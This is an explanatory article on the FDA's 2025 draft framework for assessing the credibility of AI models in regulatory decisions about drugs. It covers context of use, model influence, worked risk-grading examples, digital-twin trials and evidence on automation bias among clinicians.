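# Risk-based credibility assessment for AI models used in regulatory decisions

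## What a credibility assessment is and where the method came from

A credibility assessment is a procedure for deciding how far to trust a computer model when its output serves as evidence in a regulatory decision. Engineers first developed it for simulations of medical devices, such as a calculation of which size of knee implant will fail first under repeated load. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and many medical devices may be sold in the United States, proposed a version for artificial intelligence (AI) in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The agency defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. Most AI in drug development is machine learning, in which a program improves at a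 task by adjusting itself to data.

Drug companies can use AI models for tasks such as predicting how a drug will move through the body (which can replace some animal studies), picking out side effects from thousands of reports after a drug is on sale, and helping to choose the settings of a production line. The sponsor (the company or other party that submits evidence to the FDA or acts under its rules) then relies on the output to argue that a drug is safe, effective or well made.

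The FDA's reviewers did not build the model, and they often cannot follow how it reached its answer. In the draft, the FDA names several difficulties. Training data vary in size, in quality and in how well they represent the people or processes in question, which can bias the results. The mathematics inside a model can be too complex for anyone to explain a particular output. A model's accuracy in use is hard to quantify, and it can change when incoming data start to differ from the training data.

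### Trust for one use

The same model can be good enough for one decision and dangerous in another, so a general verdict on it would not solve the reviewers' problem. Suppose a model uses blood tests to identify nine in ten of the patients who will have a severe reaction to a drug. If a physician uses it to decide which files to read first, missing the tenth patient does little harm, because she will read the other files later. If a trial team uses it to send every patient with a low score home without further checks, the missed patient has the reaction at home. The model's error rate may also differ between the hospital patients it was trained on and the older outpatients who receive the drug next year.

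For this reason the FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance "for a particular COU", or context of use. The context of use is the model's exact role and scope in answering a stated question, including what other evidence the sponsor will use alongside it. A sponsor who takes a well-tested model into a new context of use therefore has to show again that it is good enough there, although some of the old evidence may still apply.

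### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The evidence comes from activities that engineers had named and refined long before anyone applied them to AI. One of these is verification, which checks that the software does the calculation its designers intended. For physics-based models, which compute an outcome from equations for stress, flow or electrical current, *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) divides verification into two parts. Code verification looks for bugs by running the program on a problem with a known exact solution. Its most stringent form relies on the fact that these programs divide space into a mesh of small cells. If the cells have width *h*, the error should be roughly *C* × *h*^*p*, where *C* is a constant and the exponent *p* follows from the numerical method. If halving *h* reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02, the error has fallen by a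 factor of 4, or 2², so the observed *p* is 2. The code passes if theory also gives 2. Calculation verification then estimates the numerical error in the real problem, which has no known exact solution, by refining the mesh and the time steps and watching how the result settles.

A trained neural network has no mesh to refine, so verification is simpler for AI models. The FDA asks for quality control showing that the code is free of errors and the calculations are accurate.

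Validation compares the model's output with a comparator, a set of real measurements obtained outside the model. Verification cannot replace validation, because a program with no bugs can still solve the wrong equations. Viceconti and colleagues insist that no validation has taken place without comparator data. The comparator for an implant simulation is often a bench experiment. For an AI model, it may be patients' recorded outcomes or hand measurements of the product that the model inspects.

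Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a model's output could be off and identifies the sources of that uncertainty. In a physics-based model, these are the simplifying assumptions, the numerical solution and inputs that aren't known exactly. The comparator measurements add their own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is large, Viceconti and colleagues call a model suspect even when it closely matches experiment, because the match gives little assurance about the next prediction. For AI models, the FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance figure and suggests repeating runs to see how much the output varies.

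The remaining issue is the distance between the test and the use, which engineers call applicability. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around the stem of an artificial hip. Its validation may rest on strain measurements in a synthetic bone under controlled load, while its context of use includes the full range of patients' anatomies, bone tissue and movements. Good agreement in the bench test supports using the model for patients only to the extent that the test conditions resemble theirs.

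Machine learning requires a distinction between development data and test data that mattered less in physics-based modelling. Development data include training data, which set the model's internal weights, and tuning data, which developers use to choose among a few candidate versions. Test data are held back to measure the finished model. A model can memorise peculiarities of its development data and score well on them without learning patterns that hold elsewhere, so only the test data give a fair measurement. The FDA suggests, for example, taking test data from a different clinical trial or health care system. Many machine-learning practitioners call the tuning step "validation", a usage the FDA avoids. A model described as "validated" in the machine-learning literature may therefore never have been tested on independent data.

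### From simulated implants to AI

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes technical standards for industry, set up a committee on models of medical devices in 2010. Between late 2015 and 2016, the US Congress and the European Parliament both urged their drug and device regulators to accept simulation as evidence, as Viceconti and colleagues recount. In 2016 the FDA told device makers how to report simulation studies. ASME released its standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), in November 2018. Device companies and regulators had worked on it together, as Morrison, Pendy and colleagues (2018) noted shortly before publication.

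Engineers already had textbooks and standards on how to verify and validate a model, but no agreed way to decide how much testing was enough. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, a 2019 paper on simulated patients for testing critical-care devices, explains that ASME's V&V 40 standard guides the user to the rigour a given use requires, rather than giving step-by-step instructions for the tests. The required rigour depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and what follows if the decision is wrong. The user then sets a level of effort for each of 23 credibility factors, which are aspects of the testing such as software quality or the comparator.

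The standard was developed for device laboratories, and *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, a 2024 paper on trials with simulated patients, points out that V&V 40 assumes a single validation comparator and uses language suited to bench tests. The FDA still built its own framework around the standard. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, described the agency's December 2021 draft as a nine-step framework that relied heavily on V&V 40. The final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), came out on 16 November 2023. It covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* pointed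 out at the time.

The January 2025 draft extended the approach to AI and to drugs, and the FDA presented it as its first guidance on AI in the development of drugs and biological products. In preparing it, the agency drew on an expert workshop in December 2022 and two discussion papers from May 2023, which received more than 800 comments. In a footnote, the FDA states that it took the question of interest, the context of use and the grading of risk from V&V 40, and acknowledges that ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models.

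Those three elements transfer easily because they concern the decision, and a wrong decision about a patient does the same harm whether the prediction came from an equation or a neural network. The testing transfers less well because a machine-learning model's behaviour depends largely on its training data, whereas an engineer can examine the physical laws in an implant model independently of any dataset. The FDA therefore asks for a lot of detail in the draft's section on evidence about where the data came from, who labelled them and how the developers kept the test data separate.

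### The seven steps

The FDA arranges the assessment as follows:

1. Define the question of interest: the specific question, decision or concern that the model helps to answer.
2. Define the context of use: the model's role and scope, and the other evidence beside it.
3. Assess the model risk: the possibility that the output leads to a wrong and harmful decision.
4. Develop a plan to establish the model's credibility, with effort in proportion to the risk.
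5. Execute the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk grade and the plan with its staff before running the tests, when disagreements about either are easier to settle. It illustrates steps 1 to 3 with two hypothetical cases, one from a clinical trial and one from a factory. It gives no examples for steps 4 to 7 because, it says, the right activities depend on the details of each development programme. Sponsors therefore have much firmer guidance on how to grade a model than on how much evidence each grade requires.

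### What the draft covers

The draft applies when a model produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. "Drug" includes animal medicines and biological products such as vaccines. "Regulatory decision" includes both the FDA's own rulings, such as an approval, and the actions that companies take to comply with its rules. A manufacturer that uses a model to help decide whether to release a batch is therefore within scope, even though no FDA reviewer takes part in that decision.

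The draft does not cover drug discovery. A molecule that a model proposes still has to go through laboratory and clinical testing. The draft also excludes AI used for office efficiency, such as allocating staff or drafting a submission, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. For example, a language model that drafts a study report would no longer be excluded if it also altered the figures.

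The recommendations are for sponsors and other interested parties, and do not cover the several AI tools that the FDA's own staff use. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) describes Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and the agency's plans for AI agents to support reviews and inspections.

### How often sponsors submit AI evidence

The FDA's drug centre received one new drug application with AI components in 2016. An official there reported three submissions for 2018 and 170 for 2022 (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components*). The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* puts the centre's total for 2016 to 2023 at more than 500 and includes these submissions in the experience behind the draft. By October 2025 the total since 2016 had passed 1,000, another official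 said at a workshop (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA officials*). In 2024 alone, 248 applications to test a new drug in people had AI elements. Most of the submissions concerned cancer drugs, and typical uses were selecting patients, predicting outcomes and monitoring safety after approval. These totals include any submission with an AI element, however minor, so they do not measure how many decisions depended on a model.

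### Legal status

The FDA had not published a final version of the guidance by early December 2026, almost two years after the draft. The draft is labeled "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind the agency or the public. The word "should" in the draft indicates a recommendation, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the law. The laws on drug safety, trials and manufacturing apply in full whether or not a sponsor follows the draft.

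When the draft came out, the FDA described the approach as consistent with how its staff were already reviewing applications with AI components. A sponsor who ignores the framework can therefore still expect questions about the issues it covers.

It is uncertain when the agency will finish the document. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drug centre's new and revised drafts for the year, includes one on AI in manufacturing but no revised credibility draft, though it does not cover final versions. Eglovitch reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026) that the centre added a planned document in July on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left by then. Tala Fakhouri, a listed FDA contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau that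 it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work on AI. In early December the post of acting commissioner was about to change hands again, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Since 16 November 2026, under a presidential order, the FDA (2026) has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents. The 2025 draft keeps its original wording until its next substantive revision.

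## Stating the question and the model's role

In the first two steps, the sponsor states a question and describes the model's role in answering it, called the context of use. These descriptions largely determine the risk grade in step 3, before testing begins. The FDA tells sponsors to rate decision consequence from the question alone. Model influence depends on the context of use, because the sponsor lists the other evidence there. Careless or convenient wording in either description can therefore change the grade even if the model and the patients stay the same.

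### What the question must contain

In the draft, the FDA adds little to its one-line definition of the question of interest. It has explained the idea more fully to device makers, because its simulation guidance for them uses the same term. Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the FDA, told them in a January 2024 webinar that the question should be about the real world, not the model, and as precise as the planned use allows. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For a metal implant, he suggested asking whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial load it is likely to meet.

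"Does the model predict fractures accurately?" may be a good research question, but it is unsuitable for a risk assessment. It doesn't mention a patient, so nobody could say how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), drug regulators have also agreed on an international modelling guideline, M15, which covers machine learning as well as older methods. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July 2026. Under M15, the question can be broader than the model's intended use, as long as it reflects what the sponsor needs to know at that stage of the development programme. A sponsor with several questions should fill in a separate assessment table for each.

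### What the context of use must contain

The FDA wants the context of use to describe in detail what the sponsor will model and how it will use the outputs. It should also name any other evidence, such as animal or clinical studies. Under M15, the EMA also expects a description of the data behind the model. Pathmanathan's list for device makers includes the key inputs and their sources.

The FDA does not define "role" and "scope" separately, but its two examples show the difference. The role is what the output is used for, such as sorting trial participants into two groups. The scope is the extent to which the output determines the decision.

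The other evidence has to be listed at this stage because a model's influence is its share of the total evidence. In Pathmanathan's implant example, the context of use combines simulation with physical fatigue tests. If the manufacturer dropped the physical tests, the simulation would have to support the whole answer, so its influence would rise even if the software stayed the same. An early list also lets reviewers check that the other evidence exists and addresses the same question.

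### Drug A: who may go home after a dose

In the FDA's clinical example, a drug in development can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours of observation after dosing, and the data showed that some were at low risk. For a new study, the sponsor proposes an AI model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Low-risk participants would go home after the dose, and staff would monitor them as outpatients.

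The question of interest is which participants are at low risk and "do not need inpatient monitoring". The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups. Its scope covers the whole decision because the sponsor proposes to use nothing else to decide who receives inpatient monitoring.

The model's influence is therefore high. The FDA also rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction somewhere without proper treatment. Because both ratings are high, the model risk is high.

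The opposite mistake, keeping a low-risk participant in hospital, takes up a bed and a day of that person's time. The grade is based on the more harmful error.

### Drug B: how full the vials are

Drug B is an injectable medicine in commercial production, sold in multidose vials. Fill volume is a critical quality attribute, meaning it must stay within set limits for the product to be acceptable. The manufacturer wants an AI system to analyse camera images of every vial and detect deviations in the fill level. The question of interest is "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?"

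The model's role is to use camera images to detect a deviation in volume. Its scope is narrower than in the clinical case because the camera system is not the only basis for releasing the product. The manufacturer also measures the volume independently in a representative sample from each batch before release.

An error by the model could still affect patients. If a vial holds too little, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount, or may pool several vials to make one dose. The FDA warns that either could lead to medication errors, so it rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high. It rates the model's influence as low because a sample of vials from each batch is also measured, though it is debatable whether a sample can make up for errors in a system that inspects every vial. Together, the two ratings give a medium model risk.

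The batch measurements affect only the influence rating. They don't make an underfilled vial less harmful to the patient, so the consequence rating stays high. Without the measurements, the camera would be the sole basis for release, and Drug B would have the same ratings as Drug A.

### Rewording Drug A

The FDA grades only the original version of Drug A. The other rows in this table apply its definitions to changed versions.

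| Version of the Drug A proposal | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone determines who goes home | High | High | High |
| A physician confirms each discharge but sees only the model's result | High | High | High |
| A physician examines each participant and can overrule the model | Low or medium | High | Medium or high |
| Everyone stays in hospital, and the model picks out those who need closer monitoring | High | Low or medium | Probably medium |
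| The model picks out those who need closer monitoring, and the rest go home | High | High | High |

A physician's confirmation doesn't change the consequence rating, because the question is still which participants can safely leave. Its effect on the model's influence depends on what else the physician knows. In the device webinar, Pathmanathan put influence at the lower end when a clinician uses the software's output alongside other information, and high when the output alone determines the treatment. A physician who sees only the words "low risk" adds no evidence, while one who examines the participant, takes a history and orders a new ECG adds a good deal. Rereading the laboratory values the model has already used falls somewhere in between, and the FDA doesn't explain how to count such overlapping evidence.

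It also matters which results the physician reviews. Suppose the sponsor promises that a physician will check every participant whom the model places in the high-risk group. Those participants are staying in hospital anyway, so the check would miss the dangerous errors, which occur when the model wrongly places someone in the low-risk group and that person is sent home.

If a sponsor relies on a physician to lower the grade, the evaluation changes too, because the FDA wants it to cover the performance of the person and the model together when a person is part of the process. Suppose 50 participants in a trial will have the reaction and the model wrongly places 5 of them in the low-risk group. If the physicians catch 3 of those errors, 2 of the participants go home, but if they approve every classification, all 5 do. The context of use could be worded the same way in both trials, and testing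 the model alone would give the same error rate.

It is unsettled how much credit a sponsor should get for such a physician. PhRMA, a trade group for large drug companies in the United States, asked the FDA to clarify how a human in the loop affects the risk assessment. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, an article on the regulatory record of AI in health research, lists this among the questions the framework does not yet answer.

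Changing the question to "which participants need closer monitoring?" can also affect the consequence rating. If every participant still spends 24 hours in hospital and the model only selects who gets extra checks, a high-risk participant whom the model misses is in hospital when the reaction starts. The reaction is just as severe but less likely to go untreated. The FDA recommends weighing both the severity and the probability of the harm, so the rating could reasonably fall.

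The question of which participants need close monitoring also fits a trial in which everyone else goes home. Choosing who is monitored then also determines who leaves, so the sponsor has only described the same decision by naming those who stay instead of those who leave. A participant who needs monitoring but is missed would still be sent home, so the risk grade should stay high.

This ambiguity is a weakness in the method. If the sponsor mentions sending people home only in the context of use, an assessor who follows the FDA's instruction and rates the consequence from the question alone could miss it. The agency's own question for Drug A avoids this problem because it includes the loss of inpatient monitoring. A good question of interest states the decision and what will happen to the people in each group it creates.

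A question that is too broad distorts the influence rating. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A asked, "Is the new trial safe for participants?" Animal studies, earlier trials, the choice of dose and the rules for stopping the trial all bear on the answer. The model's contribution looks small beside that evidence, so a sponsor could argue for low influence and a medium risk. Yet the model would still determine, with no other check, which participants go home. M15 creates this danger by giving sponsors latitude over how broad the question is. A separate table for the discharge decision would largely remove it.

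### When the stated use is narrower than the real one

A context of use can describe the plan accurately and still mislead readers about how the model is used in practice. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A describes the model as supplying "a risk score to support the investigator's judgement about monitoring". By this description, the investigator decides and the model has modest influence. But the clinic doses 40 people a day and has 10 beds. Staff have only a few minutes for each participant, so they send home everyone with a low score. The model's actual influence is therefore close to what it was in the original proposal.

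The stated population can also be too narrow. A sponsor may limit the context of use to adults with healthy kidneys, because the test data came from such people, and then enrol older participants with kidney disease. The two ratings might not change, but the test results would seem to apply to these participants when they do not. A narrow limit is legitimate if the sponsor enforces it, for example with software that gives no score for anyone outside the tested group.

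Splitting a system into parts has a similar effect. One model might estimate the drug level in a participant's blood, and a second might use that estimate to assign the participant to a risk group. If the sponsor assesses the first model separately, it looks like a minor input, even though an error in it could lead to the wrong participant being sent home. PhRMA also asked the FDA how it would treat models that combine several others. Under M15, the EMA defines the context of use as the role and scope of "the model(s)" used to answer the question, which suggests a single description for the whole chain of models.

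The FDA provides no checklist for detecting a context of use that is too narrow, but its definitions suggest what a reviewer could ask:

- What would staff do if the model were unavailable tomorrow? If they could still decide from the other evidence, low influence is plausible. If they would have to keep everyone in hospital, the model was carrying the decision.
- What happens to a participant after a low-risk result if nobody intervenes? A process that discharges people by default relies on the model more than one that waits for a physician to act.
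- What does the physician see, when, and with how much time? A physician who records an opinion before seeing the score adds more independent evidence than one who starts from the score.
- How often do physicians overrule the model, and do they do so in the right cases? A low rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking. The sponsor can find out by giving physicians test cases in which the model's answer is known to be wrong.
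- Do the trial protocol, staff instructions and entry criteria match the context of use?

The plan a sponsor brings to the FDA for early discussion should contain at least the question, the context of use, the risk grade and the proposed tests. Under M15, the EMA expects a written justification for every rating of low, medium or high, and a reviewer can compare those reasons with the trial's procedures. Some uses get less scrutiny in advance. For safety monitoring after a drug is on sale, companies generally keep their procedures on file and show them to the FDA on request, such as during an inspection. A misleading context of use could then guide the work for a long time before anyone outside the company read it.

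The wording may also change after testing. If the results are too weak for the risk grade, the FDA allows the sponsor to reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence, or to revise the context of use. For Drug A, the sponsor might add a blood test six hours after the dose and discharge only participants who pass it. But if the sponsor only replaces "determines" with "informs", participants are treated the same way as before, and a reviewer can ask which procedure is different under the new text.

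The FDA takes its two cases only as far as step 3. It rates Drug A's model as high risk and Drug B's as medium risk, but does not say what evidence would be enough for either. For Drug A, it does not say how many missed reactions would be acceptable or how many participants the test would need. For Drug B, it gives no figure for how small a shortfall the camera must detect or how often the camera may pass an underfilled vial.

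## How much weight the model carries in the decision

The FDA defines model influence as the contribution of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. In M15, the EMA calls it the "intended weight" of the model's results in the decision, considering any additional data. Influence is generally high if the model is the only source of evidence, but the EMA allows a rating of low or medium if considerable evidence comes from elsewhere. Neither agency gives a formula or a threshold between ratings.

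Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Europe's pharmaceutical industry wants more clarity on ICH's modeling guideline* that two companies, Pharmetheus and Parexel, couldn't clearly separate influence from "model impact" during the consultation on M15. In the final text, impact means how far the modelling strategy departs from what regulators normally expect. A familiar type of model that supplies all the evidence can therefore have high influence and low impact. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development* that the final version also added the rule about sole sources.

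### Three ways to measure influence

The agencies' wording suggests that a model's weight is its share of the total evidence. Statisticians can calculate such a share when two sources estimate the same number. Suppose a model estimates that a drug slows a patient's decline by 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and a small trial estimates 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The usual method weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error. This gives weights of 1 and 0.25, so the model gets 80% of the total weight and the combined estimate is 3.6 points. But a standard error doesn't account for bias, so a precise model that is consistently wrong would still get 80%. Most submissions also combine animal studies, laboratory tests and predictions that have no common scale, so their shares can't be calculated this way.

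A sponsor could also estimate how much weight the model carries by making each decision twice, with and without the model's output, and counting how many decisions change.

The sponsor could also look only at the cases where the model and the other evidence conflict, and count how often the model prevails. Psychologists have a graded version of this for a person who revises a numerical estimate after receiving advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe it as the weight of advice:

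weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of the AI estimate is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the AI estimate and 1 if they adopt it completely.

These measures can give different ratings for the same trial. Suppose a physician examines each of 200 participants in the Drug A trial and records an opinion before seeing the model's result. The model then supplies roughly half the evidence, since each participant has two assessments. The physician's opinion matches the model's result for 196 participants, so removing the model would change at most 4 decisions, or 2%. But the protocol requires staff to follow the model whenever the two differ. An assessor could defend a rating of medium based on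 the model's share of the evidence, low based on the number of decisions it could change, or high based on the rule for resolving disagreements.

The 2% is the least reassuring of these figures because it depends on the model having worked well so far. If a laboratory changed its test kit and the model wrongly placed 30 more participants in the low-risk group, staff would send all 30 home over the physician's objections. A different protocol might let the model overrule the physician to keep someone in hospital but not to discharge them. The model's dangerous errors would then harm someone only if the physician made the same mistake.

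For safety, the useful quantity is therefore how often a harmful error by the model would get past everything else:

chance of a wrong decision through the model = chance that the model makes the error × chance that nothing else catches it

The second factor is not either agency's definition of influence. It does, however, give a way to check whether a low rating is deserved.

### The ladder of digital twins

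In drug trials, a digital twin is often a model that predicts how a patient would have fared without the new drug. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) uses the term more broadly and ranks the applications of digital twins in five levels, by how much of the trial's data the model generates.

| Level | What the model generates | What researchers still observe | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
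| 1. Prognostic score | One score per patient | Baseline data, treatment and all outcomes | Make a randomised comparison more precise |
| 2. Response trajectory | Outcomes at later visits | Baseline data, treatment and early outcomes | Decide sooner whether to continue |
| 3. Virtual control | Each patient's outcome without the drug | Baseline data and outcomes on the drug | Shrink or replace the control arm |
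| 4. Synthetic population | Individual baseline profiles | Published averages for the target population | Plan, or compare indirectly with another trial |
| 5. Fully synthetic trial | Patients and outcomes | Nothing from the future trial | Rehearse a trial design |

At level 1, the model has little influence because the trial still assigns patients to drug or control at random, and the analysis uses everyone's real outcome. The model adds a score calculated from baseline data alone. If the score has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the variance of the estimated drug effect falls to about 1 − ρ² times its value without the score. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.75, so the trial needs about a quarter fewer patients for the same precision. If the score predicts nothing, the trial doesn't get this reduction, but the comparison stays fair.

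At level 2, forecasts stand in for the outcomes of visits that have not happened yet. The early outcomes constrain the forecasts, but they can't rule out a later change in the course of the disease. A poor forecast could lead a company to abandon a good drug. If the trial continues, the real outcomes eventually replace the forecasts.

Level 3 removes a more important check because virtual controls replace the control arm completely. The estimated drug effect is the average of each patient's observed outcome minus the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts a decline of 10 points without the drug, but ordinary care has improved since the training data were collected and the true decline would be 8. The drug then looks 2 points better than it is. Enrolling more patients would reduce random error but not this bias, and the trial has no untreated patients who could reveal it. Yang therefore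 puts this use at the high end of influence when it supports a regulatory conclusion. Keeping a smaller control arm and adding virtual controls to it is less risky because the real controls still provide a comparison.

Levels 4 and 5 provide even fewer observations for correcting the model. At level 5, errors in the invented patients also contribute to errors in their outcomes. A sponsor that used such data to claim that a drug works would rely on the model even more than at level 3.

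The model's influence rises with each level only if the question stays the same, and in practice the question usually changes. Yang regards levels 2, 4 and 5 mainly as planning tools. A sponsor might use a fully synthetic trial to decide how many patients to enrol, then run a real randomised trial to find out whether the drug works. The model generated all the data in the synthetic trial and may have had high influence on the enrolment decision, but it has little influence on the conclusion about the drug, because that evidence comes from real patients.

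### Whether other evidence catches the model's errors

A sponsor who wants a lower influence rating usually adds other evidence. For Drug B, the camera's influence was rated low because a sample from each batch is also measured. The FDA gives no sample size, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the manufacturer measures 50 vials chosen at random from a batch of 100,000 that the camera has passed. If a fraction *p* of the batch is underfilled, the chance of finding at least one such vial is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50.

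- If 5% of the vials are underfilled, perhaps because one of 20 filling nozzles is partly blocked, the chance is 92%.
- If 1% are underfilled, it is 39%.
- If 0.1% are underfilled, perhaps after a brief jam, it is 5%.

In the last case, the sample will probably miss all 100 underfilled vials, and they will go to hospitals. The manufacturer would have to measure about 3,000 vials for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample is likely to catch a widespread fault that the camera overlooks, but unlikely to catch a rare one. Yet a manufacturer has the most reason to inspect every vial when faults are rare. The decision about vials with rare faults depends almost entirely on the camera, so a low rating for its influence is hard to defend.

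A second check on every vial would do more, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the camera and a second device each miss 1% of underfilled vials. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. If the second device is another camera under the same poor lighting, both might miss the same 1 in 100. A scale would be a better second device because it doesn't depend on lighting.

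Statisticians can build a check of this kind into a trial without a control arm. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, 2026) recommend testing the digital twin model on past patients who did not receive the drug and whose outcomes are known. Their method gives more weight to past patients who resemble those in the trial, then corrects the estimated drug effect for the model's average error. Suppose patients on the drug decline by 7 points and the model predicts a decline of 10 without it, so the apparent benefit is 3. If the model overestimates decline by 2 points in the weighted past patients, the corrected benefit is 1.

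Bertolini and colleagues argue that, with this method, the twin's influence is low when the past patients are highly relevant and researchers understand how they differ from the trial's patients, and high when the predictions have to be used on their own. The correction would not help with the level 3 error described above if the past patients had received the same outdated care as those in the training data.

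The team, from the digital-twin company Unlearn.AI, tested the method on two completed randomised trials by treating each arm as if it had no control group. In a trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the average error was about 6% of a standard deviation with the correction and 11% with the alternatives, though the confidence intervals were too wide to establish a difference. When the researchers removed some of the past patients who most resembled those in the trial, every method became less accurate, and the uncorrected model had the smallest error. How well the correction works therefore depends on how closely the past patients resemble those in the trial.

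### Whether human reviewers catch them

The other common way to lower the model's influence is to have a person review its output. That fails if the reviewer just adopts the model's answer. Several recent experiments have measured automation bias, the excessive reliance on automated output, in medical experts.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians which treatments patients with acute respiratory failure needed. Each clinician judged three written cases unaided and six with AI input. The main analysis covered predictions that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, about 89% of which were wrong. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time unaided and 50% of the time when they saw these predictions. They would have been right only about 11% of the time if they had always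 followed the AI. Their review caught many of the AI's errors, but fewer than their unaided accuracy would suggest, so a sponsor who tested the clinicians and the model separately would overestimate the protection that clinician review provides.

The researchers also tried hiding the suspect predictions and telling clinicians that the model deferred to them. Accuracy partly recovered, but the deferrals also influenced the clinicians, who more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had.

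Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while the group given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

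Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect on a narrower task, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but experts abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. On average, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's first estimate. Time pressure increased that weight and made the resulting errors larger, though not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

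An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the drop could be quite different in a clinic using a real tool.

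There is also evidence that experts resist bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs, and many of the positive results came from paid online workers with little reason to check the advice. The same doubt applies to *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which Shaw and Nave gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its correct ones 92.7% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. These figures are weak evidence of how a physician responsible for a trial participant would respond to a model's advice.

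In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses and usually recognised them when supervising the model. Because this figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it can't include errors that they all overlooked.

The design of the review affects how well people correct for a model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. For Drug A, that is a reason to make overruling the model as easy as accepting it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors. Those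 who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the ratings came from three other language models, so this safeguard also relied on AI.

Some reviewers rely on the model too little. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to do so. Such a reviewer reduces the model's influence but may make the decisions worse. A low influence rating therefore means that less depends on the model, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

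Kandikatla and Radeljić (*AI and Human Oversight*, 2025) grade the risk before choosing the form of human oversight, which avoids crediting reviewers too early. They rate a bank's loan model as having high influence, then give a loan officer the final decision because the risk is high. The FDA's draft permits a similar separation because it lists controls that reduce the risk separately from additional evidence that lowers the model's influence. A physician who only signs a list of discharges is at most a control that reduces the risk.

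### Influence as an agreed judgement

One reply to these difficulties is that the agencies never meant influence to be a measurement. The FDA says that assessing model risk is a matter of expertise and judgement among sponsors, other interested parties and its own staff. M15, which the FDA has also issued as final guidance, likewise relies on written reasons and early discussion. Choosing between low, medium and high requires much less precision than setting a percentage, and people who know the product can weigh kinds of evidence that no formula could combine.

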